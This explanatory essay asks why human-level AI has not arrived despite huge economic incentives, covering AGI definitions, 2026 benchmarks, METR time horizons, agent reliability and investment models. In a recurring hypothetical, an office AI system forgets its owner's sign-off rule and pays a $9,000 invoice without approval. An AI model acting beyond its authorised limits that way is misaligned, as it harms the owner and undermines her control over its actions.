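# Why human-level AI has not been built despite large economic incentives

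## What is the puzzle, and what counts as a human-level system?

A human-level AI system is one that can do substantially all the work a competent person can do, at comparable quality. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, although people disagree about what the term covers. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, traces the goal of building one to the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where modern AI research began. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026).

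The commercial motive has been obvious for most of that time. Employers pay tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages, and the owner of a machine that could do the same work could earn a good part of that. Much smaller opportunities rarely last long, because someone notices them and raises the money to pursue them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are racing one another and several Chinese firms, so any of them that delayed would risk losing the money to a rival. The puzzle is why nobody has built such a machine yet.

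The absence of human-level AI seems puzzling partly because we reason from markets where people already know how to take the profit. If wheat sells for more in one town than in the next, anyone with a lorry can close the gap within days. Nobody has a proven method for building a human-level system, and a reward does not provide one. A reward increases effort, which helps only if more effort brings the date forward. A king in 1700 could have offered his whole treasury for a flight across the Atlantic and still not have seen one in his lifetime.

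Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a human-level system would earn its owner $1 trillion a year. Getting it one day sooner is then worth about $2.7 billion, so an extra $1 billion of research pays for itself if it brings the expected date forward by about nine hours. Leaving aside interest and risk, a firm should keep spending until

(value per year) × (years saved per extra dollar) = 1

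and then stop. If the prize were ten times larger, the firm would carry on to the point where the last billion saved less than an hour. A bigger prize therefore buys more spending, but how much time it buys depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall off, and the size of the prize tells us nothing about that. Heavy spending is also weak evidence that success is near, since nine hours per billion is enough to justify it. The sum is generous to the puzzle, too: it assumes that the firm keeps all the value and that its investors believe in the project.

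### How developers make and run a current model

Most of today's effort goes into large language models. A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of multiplications and additions that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data. At each point, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the parameters so that this token would have been slightly more likely. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that this simple task teaches a model so much because predicting the next word well takes grammar and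 considerable knowledge of the world.

Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the finished model takes only the two prediction operations per parameter, or about 200 billion FLOP for each token it reads or writes, but this calculation is repeated with every use.

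Pre-training alone produces a system that continues text. To get one that solves problems, developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests. A grader scores the attempt, and the training program makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks the companies' heavy reliance on this method is a bad sign. He writes that they are trying to build in skills beforehand, and that this approach would have no future if they were close to a system that learns as people do. He seems right that current systems don't learn that way, but it remains unclear whether enough built-in skills could cover most jobs anyway.

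After training, a model's parameters normally stay fixed, so, unlike people, models do not automatically update what they know from new experience. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks this is one of the problems researchers still have to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The software around the model, called the harness, partly makes up for this. It sends the model its instructions and the relevant documents, carries out the actions the model proposes (a search, a payment, an edit to a file) and saves notes. If an AI assistant seems to remember an earlier conversation, the harness has probably stored a note and added it to the text that the model reads. That text has a maximum length, called the context window.

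The harness, meaning the software around a model, makes it harder to judge what the model itself can do. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and outsiders may be unable to separate the parts. They acknowledge the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This hardly matters to an employer, who buys the whole system.

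### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Of the well-known definitions, this one is closest to what the economic incentives reward. Morris and colleagues object that some marks of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value, and that a definition in terms of value seems to require people to use the system before it counts. The second objection matters here because if a system must earn money to count as AGI, nobody can ask why an AGI is not earning money. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also distinguish general intelligence from economic value, since the iPhone brings in billions and is not generally intelligent.

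Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, and heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "And I mean all." According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, in February 2026 he proposed the Einstein Test, which would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no human could pass. A system might replace nearly every office worker on Earth and still fall short of AGI in this sense, so the test is a poor guide to when the economic returns will come.

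Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. They classify a system by generality (narrow or general) and by performance. The performance levels are Emerging (about the level of an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (at least the 90th), Exceptional, and Superhuman. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. They think most earlier writers had Competent AGI in mind, while OpenAI's wording better fits Exceptional, two levels higher. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) cites a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who consider "narrow or general" too coarse and propose five degrees of generality.

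Psychologists have a way of measuring general intelligence, but according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have mostly argued about the term without referring to it. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. They define AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. Ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, count for 10% each. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. The totals are also dated, since their project page still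 showed only those two models in August 2026.

These definitions also differ in which humans they compare AI systems with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues, who want to measure general faculties such as attention and memory, propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Skilled adults are the right comparison for the economic puzzle, because an employer choosing between an AI system and an accountant does not care how the system compares with a random adult.

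Definitions also differ on whether they include physical work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Science Friday that definitions of AGI usually leave it out, so a system could qualify without being able to fix the plumbing. The standard of "all the work a competent person can do" includes physical work. A system that could do only the work done on a computer would still be enormously valuable, and it would be easier to achieve.

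### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a ten-person firm puts a system that can pass the bar and accountancy exams in charge of its office for a month. The system answers any single email well. In the first week, the owner tells it that she signs off every invoice over $5,000 herself, which a temp with no degree would probably remember. By the third week, the text that the surrounding software sends to the model no longer includes that instruction, and the system pays a $9,000 bill without asking her.

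This system is not AGI by Hassabis's definition, because one missing ability is enough to fail. It also fails the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues, though the shortfall could look small. A system with full marks on everything except long-term memory storage would score 90%, but they warn that such a system would have a kind of "amnesia" whatever its total score. Their battery includes an item for the invoice problem, which tests whether a system keeps applying a user's rules and corrections over time without being prompted. The system probably isn't AGI under OpenAI's wording either, since a system that somebody must watch for forgotten instructions is hardly "highly autonomous".

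The levels of Morris and colleagues give it the best chance of the four. They require competence at most cognitive tasks, so a system that did badly at month-long jobs and well at nearly everything shorter might count as Competent AGI. But they also make the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, and learning the owner's rule is a modest example of that ability. Whether the system qualifies therefore depends on how one counts tasks, which nobody has settled.

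Human help complicates the definition further. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition based on psychological tests does not state whether performance under prompting is enough. If a clerk pasted the owner's rules into the system every morning, it might get through the month without a mistake, but the owner would still be paying the clerk whose wage she wanted to save. A system that passes the exams but needs this help is not human-level if we judge it by the work it can take over.

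### The possible answers

There are five broad answers to the puzzle, and several could be true at once or at different dates.

Human-level AI may already exist. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived but did not define it, as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* notes. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a similar claim in 2023, arguing that language models could already do things they had not been directly trained to do. Anyone who accepts such a claim still has to explain why these systems have not made the money expected of human-level AI.

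Perhaps nobody could have built a human-level system yet at any price. The necessary chips, data or ideas may have had to come in sequence, each depending on the last, so a tenfold budget in 1990 would have bought little more than better-equipped laboratories. If so, the return to effort was close to zero, and there is no puzzle for the years when this was true.

A third possibility is that people could have built human-level AI but went about it badly, by spending too little or on the wrong thing. Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI through the lean years of the 1990s, told Musser that if you talked then about building thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". The complaint today is about spending on the wrong thing. Fortune (2025) describes an industry built on the presumption that "scale is all you need", and David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology,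 argues in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) that if AGI needs a fundamentally different approach, no amount of building will get the current one there. His argument depends on that condition, and another interviewee in the same article considers a stall unlikely.

Developers may also be holding back. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This statement of intent doesn't show that OpenAI has delayed any work, and one firm's pause would delay human-level AI only if that firm is ahead or its rivals pause too.

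The remaining answer is that human-level ability partly exists but has not yet produced matching income. Morris and colleagues observe that legal, ethical or social obstacles can keep a technically capable system from producing economic value. Such obstacles can delay income long after a system is built, but how long is disputable. Companies routinely hire strangers despite the expense and the real risk of choosing badly, whereas a model that had proved itself in one job could fill a thousand more the same day. If systems could do the whole job, firms would probably adopt them faster than they hire people, so income from AI far below the wage bill would be a sign that the systems cannot do it.

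## How close are the best systems of 2026 to human level?

The best AI systems now outdo almost everyone at some kinds of work, but they still can't take over most whole jobs. Nobody has yet built a human-level system, if that means one that can do substantially all the work a competent person can. But some evidence suggests otherwise, and estimates of how long a task these systems can handle differ by a factor of thirty or more.

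### The claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, called this the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Shortly afterwards, NVIDIA's CEO, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition, test or threshold. Both also run companies that gain if investors believe them.

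Nature had published a more careful case in February, in a comment by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argue that people set the bar for machines too high. Since no single human can do everything, a machine should need only broad competence to count as generally intelligent, not perfection or a humanlike mind. They conclude that current language models meet this standard.

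They may well be right about the word "intelligent". A surgeon who can't cook is still intelligent, and cooking isn't part of her job. But a language model's gaps affect the work it is meant to do. The system that forgot the owner's rule about invoices was failing at the office work the owner wanted it for. So one can accept the argument in Nature and still think that no employer can yet buy a human-level worker.

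The psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had proposed. They agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description, writing Pulitzer-quality books with little human help, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. This is a fair test of the grander claims, but it doesn't measure human level in the economic sense well, because most competent accountants would fail it.

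There is no generally accepted test of whether a system has reached human level, as AGI Society acknowledges. It compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game, but some of the evidence comes from earlier GPT models, and nobody has tested Astra directly on some of the proposed abilities. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar environments, but the test's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra's scores on other tests vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, since one test may contain harder problems. Still, such a wide gap is odd for a supposed general worker.

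Of the older tests proposed for human-level AI, Nils Nilsson's employment test is the most relevant to the economic puzzle, because it measures the share of human jobs that a machine can do acceptably.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had failed to prove it since it was proposed in 1859.

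Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but can't confirm that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, so reviewers had to check the statement separately. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched it with the version in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library.

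The day after the release, the two organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had run several proof checkers on an exported copy so that nothing hidden in the original files could interfere. In Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* (Bloomberg), Andrew Sutherland of MIT said he had verified the proof on his own computer and seen at least three other verifications. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

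The proof is very probably correct, but by early December the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its rules require a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human, including Alpöge, yet fully understands the argument.

The result shows a good deal about what Claude can do, but less about what it can do alone. Alpöge steered the search for about six weeks. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and, according to Hindustan Times, found a replacement for the one technique in it that fails for whole numbers. Claude worked out how to extend the replacement far enough, and Alpöge wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me". Very few people could have made either contribution. A system that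 can do this has passed human level at one kind of work, but it had an expert to choose the direction and an automatic checker that caught every mistake, which few office jobs have.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure for comparing them with human workers, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and looked at how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer.

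To turn these results into a single number, METR fits a logistic curve. In simplified form, the model's chance of completing a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls. METR estimates h and k from the model's successes and failures. Take a model with h = 4 hours and k = 1. It completes 50% of four-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour, so it matters a great deal which of the two somebody is quoting.

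A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model may finish them in minutes. It also doesn't cover all four-hour jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with people who have little or no prior context, such as new hires or freelancers, and its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a day in programming might have a horizon of minutes in another field.

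The method also needs tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly everything in the set, the data show no clear fall in success, and many values of h fit about equally well. This had already happened by the spring of 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could say that it was better than its predecessors but not by how much. METR had already enlarged the set in January, and its new estimates for 14 models fell mostly within the old error margins (METR, 2026). By May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

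Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing five engineers on each of fifty month-long tasks would take about 20 years of paid work, and the models would have changed several times before anyone finished. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's enlarged set, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates. An error in those estimates would cause an error in the measured time horizon.

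The exponential trend continued on the new set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they are only a rough indication.

The models did much worse on METR's open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of the job of METR's own staff. The staff scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI claims, said he was not surprised. Two tasks are a small sample, and METR chose them because they call for judgement. But models that can complete week-long tasks and still can't devise a useful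 new test seem unlikely to be able to replace the people who set them the work.

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon means very little. He objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, many of them its staff's peers, and that the tasks are artificial. The tasks in the original set are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The objection to the tasks is more serious, because nobody knows whether progress on tidy tasks carries over to untidy ones at the same rate, or at all.

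### Tests of paid work

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI tried to get closer to real jobs by building the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. That result is older than every model discussed here, so it is a poor guide to what Astra would score, but the method is good because it gives no credit for work a client couldn't use, such as 70% of an animation.

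AI systems scored far higher on GDPval, which OpenAI introduced a month earlier. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared an AI system's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the AI's product or called it a tie. The best model scored about 48% at launch, and OpenAI reported 83% for its GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

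GDPval graders compare two pieces of work, so a score of 83% doesn't mean that the model completed 83% of the tasks. Graders can prefer one report to another when neither is ready to send, and the report they prefer can be better on most points but contain an error serious enough to get its author fired. GDPval tasks also come with their instructions and documents attached, whereas in an office, finding out what the boss wants and which spreadsheet is current can be half the work. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 2.5% and the GDPval scores.

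OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a computer. OpenAI's own results are 62.6% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for Astra. Estimating how many jobs such an agent could finish requires the share of tasks it completed in full. An agent that got seven out of ten steps right on every task would score 70% with partial credit, but zero if only finished tasks counted. Counting only finished tasks is nearly always closer to an employer's situation, because somebody has to find out which three steps went wrong and redo them.

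### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Records of what agents do for their own developers avoid some of these problems, because the work is real and wasn't designed as a test. In November 2026, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compared such records with forecasts that people draw from benchmarks. According to Naam, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The forecasts use a common rule of thumb that links METR's horizons to a general index of AI capability. For recent models, the rule gives roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's.

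Google's figure can't show a trend because it comes from one chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Anthropic is largely missing from the comparison. It hasn't released similar data, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

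OpenAI has published enough to check Naam's number roughly. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives agents' estimated success rates on two ranges of task length, shown in the first two rows of the table. The other two rows come from drawing the kind of curve METR uses through those two points, taking 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes as the middles of the ranges.

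| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure matches Naam's 16 minutes without any adjustment. The order of magnitude is sound, but the exact match is partly luck, because the 80% point lies far below both ranges in the data and Naam's own unadjusted figure is lower.

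The table also shows that Naam's conclusion depends heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate. He argues that progress inside OpenAI is much slower than the forecasts, and that is true at 80%, where the implied task length grew by about a quarter in seven months. At 50% it grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. Agents got much better at long tasks while their failure rate on short ones barely changed. Naam's threshold is right for somebody who wants to delegate work without checking it, but it may hide most of the progress from somebody who wants to know whether the exponential trend is real.

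Naam adjusts OpenAI's figures upwards because ambiguous or impossible tasks, or broken tools, may have caused some of the failures. If one task in ten were impossible, the implied task length at 80% success would rise from 16 to about 26 minutes. If one in five were, it would rise to about 44 minutes, which is still a twelfth of the nine hours that the benchmark rule predicts, so no plausible adjustment closes the gap. Arguably, he shouldn't adjust for ambiguity at all, since a good employee asks when an instruction is unclear.

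Impossible tasks are a worse problem for the comparison. If more than a fifth of the assignments were impossible, neither an agent nor a person could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. OpenAI's figures don't include a human success rate on the same assignments. A human researcher's 80% horizon might also be very short, because many half-day research jobs come to nothing.

METR's times are also for a person new to the project, while a task at OpenAI would normally go to somebody who knows the code. Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. At that upper limit, the gaps of 33 and 41 times shrink to about three and four times, or roughly two doublings, which take about eight months at METR's pace. The benchmark figures still don't accurately describe what an agent can do for an experienced employee, but this adjustment weakens Naam's case that they are useless for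 forecasting.

Another objection is that researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If four-fifths of its tasks are easy, it succeeds 78% of the time. If its users come to trust it and send equal numbers of each, its success rate drops to 60%, although the agent is as good as before. Sorting the tasks by length doesn't fix this, because a two-hour task can be easy or hard. Selection can also inflate the success rate, if people keep the work they expect an agent to botch. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's own warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what its researchers delegate. Selection is a particular problem for short tasks, on which Naam's 80% figures depend. A researcher can do a ten-minute job herself in the time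 it takes to explain it, so the ones she does delegate may be unrepresentative.

OpenAI's measurements also have weaknesses, which mostly make the agents look more capable than they are. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The interventions don't necessarily contradict that claim, since interns also need supervision, but a time horizon for supervised work doesn't measure how long a task an agent can complete alone.

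The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. In OpenAI's November data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single time horizon averages over these differences, so it is an incomplete description of what agents can do.

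### Reliability over many steps

One reason why long tasks are hard is that small errors add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a task has 100 steps, any one of which can ruin the result. If the errors are independent, its chance of finishing correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task and a 13% chance of finishing a 200-step task. If it improved to 99.9% per step, it would finish the 100-step task 90% of the time and have a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-step task. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps would therefore let the agent do tasks ten times longer with the same chance of success. This is how steady gains in accuracy could produce the exponential growth in METR's charts.

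Short tasks at OpenAI fail much more often than accumulated slips would predict. By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task and an 80% chance of completing a 22-step task, so the 50% length is about three times the 80% length. In OpenAI's October figures, the 50% length is about eight times the 80% length. Many of the failures on short tasks probably have causes that don't depend on length, such as missing information, a misunderstanding at the start, or a kind of work the agent is bad at.

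Many errors can be fixed, but the calculation also assumes that every error is fatal. Programmers, for example, fix most of their mistakes when a test fails. If an agent can detect and repair nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. With a perfect checker, extra length only adds time. Alpöge's proof, at 17 million lines, is an extreme case. If each line had had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and nothing had caught the errors, the chance of getting every line right would have been about one in 24 million. Lean catches such errors, so Claude could make them and still produce a correct proof.

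Checking helps much less when nothing signals that a mistake has happened. When an agent chooses the wrong research question, no test fails. The project produces little, and people may not ask why until a year later. The models that designed useless tests for METR had no way to run their designs and find out they were useless. Repeating the work doesn't fix a misunderstanding either, because the agent will carefully do the wrong thing each time. And some errors can't be undone. By the time the owner finds the $9,000 payment on her bank statement, the money has gone.

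In such cases a person has to check the work, and whether the agent is worth using depends on how long the check takes. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and she needs half an hour to tell whether it has. If a failed attempt is worthless and she then does the job herself, she still saves an average of about 53 minutes per task. If the check takes an hour and a half, she loses time. So an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be well worth using if its work is quick to check. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024.

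## How large is the economic prize, and why has investment not matched it?

An agent that fails half the time can already be worth paying for, so a system that reliably did the whole job should be worth far more. The obvious starting point for estimating its value is what employers now pay people. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts this at about $50 trillion a year worldwide.

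No developer would collect all of it. Suppose that one company's systems did 10% of the world's work and that the company kept 10% of the value of that work. It would earn

$50 trillion × 0.10 × 0.10 = $500 billion a year

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The $50 trillion includes wages for physical work, which would need robots as well as software. Today's wages also overstate what a developer could keep charging, because the value of a job falls once machines can do it cheaply. But employers would use cheap labour for much work that nobody pays for now, and systems that did scientific research could speed up economic growth. The estimate is a guess at the order of magnitude, but any figure in that region is large enough to interest investors.

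### What an extra dollar buys

How much a firm should spend on winning this prize also depends on how much time an extra dollar saves. Suppose each doubling of total spending on a project brings the date of success forward by k years. If success is worth V dollars a year, and we ignore interest and risk, the best total to spend is

S = V × k / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Take V as $500 billion. If a doubling saves one month, the firm should spend about $60 billion in total. If it saves a year, the firm should spend about $720 billion, and if it saves five years, $3.6 trillion. The same prize justifies budgets that differ by a factor of 60.

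A prize ten times as large would justify ten times the spending, which is about 3.3 doublings. If each doubling saves a month, the firm would succeed only about three months sooner.

Three months could still matter a lot to everyone else. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) simulates an economy in which AI agents can do people's work, carry out research and make copies of themselves. In the median of 1,000 simulations, starting this process a year earlier was worth 60% of one year's GDP, with future gains discounted at 8% a year. That makes a month worth about 5% of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. The estimates for a year range from 20% of GDP at the 5th percentile to 380% at the 95th, and they assume that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them smoothly. They also measure the gain to the whole economy, whereas a company deciding whether to hire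 another thousand researchers would count only the part it expected to keep.

### The GATE model

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, built a simulation of the world economy that can estimate how much investment the prize would justify. *GATE* (2025) describes the calculation, which runs in a loop.

The model starts with investment in chips and research. Hardware research increases the amount of calculation each dollar buys, and software research increases the ability gained from each calculation. The model multiplies the amount of calculation by the efficiency of the algorithms to get "effective compute". For example, ten times as much calculation with algorithms that are twice as efficient gives 20 times the effective compute.

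Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can do. In simplified form, the share of tasks that it can automate is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C / C₀) / D

where C is the effective compute behind the largest training run, C₀ is the amount at which further automation begins, f₀ is the share already automated at that point, and D is the number of tenfold increases between there and full automation. If f₀ were 10% and D were 5, each tenfold increase would automate another 18% of all tasks.

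Developers also need compute to run the finished systems. The more they have, the more "digital workers" they can put on each automated task. But output doesn't rise in proportion, because the tasks depend on one another. Extra bookkeepers are of little use to a builder who is short of bricklayers. If AI did half of all tasks in unlimited quantities and everyone it displaced moved to the other half, the economy's effective supply of labour would rise at most about 5.8-fold, by GATE's formula with its default setting for this dependence. If the displaced workers couldn't move, the limit would be 2.9-fold.

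Finally, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Some of the investment goes back into chips and AI research, which automate more tasks and raise output again. Expanding very fast costs extra in the model, but this feedback loop is still powerful.

Potlogea and Ho report that in the GATE model, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending of all kinds for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a count by Tom's Hardware after the companies' first-quarter results. Even the 2026 figure is only about 3% of the model's optimum for 2025.

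The default simulation also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, so they tried to make the model's predictions less extreme. They first allowed for spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who didn't pay for it. This alone barely changed investment in 2025. They then made investors uncertain about AI's progress, with a 50% chance that it would never handle more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, the optimal level of investment fell from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still nearly $16 trillion.

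They say they can't fully explain the remaining gap and that it is "hard to pin down the main culprit". Their possible explanations include fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism. They also accept that investors may see something wrong with the model. On balance, they take the result as modest evidence that the world invests too little in AI, leaving aside the harm that AI might do.

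Both adjustments are milder than they sound. The one for spillovers lowers the return on research but not the return on buying chips, and the planner still gets the full value of everything the digital workers produce. A real developer would have to share most of that value with its customers. So the small effect of this adjustment doesn't show that developers' inability to keep the gains is unimportant.

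Even GATE's uncertain investors assume, in their pessimistic scenario, that compute will automate 30% of tasks exactly as planned, and Potlogea and Ho find that growth may exceed 20% a year by then. A sceptic might doubt that more compute will produce a system that remembers its instructions for a month. GATE cannot represent that doubt, because its central formula assumes that a known amount of spending will solve what is still an unsolved research problem. The model also leaves out the supply of training data. If these assumptions are right, the world is investing far too little, but it seems more likely that spending produces automation much less reliably than GATE assumes.

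### Why investors might hold back

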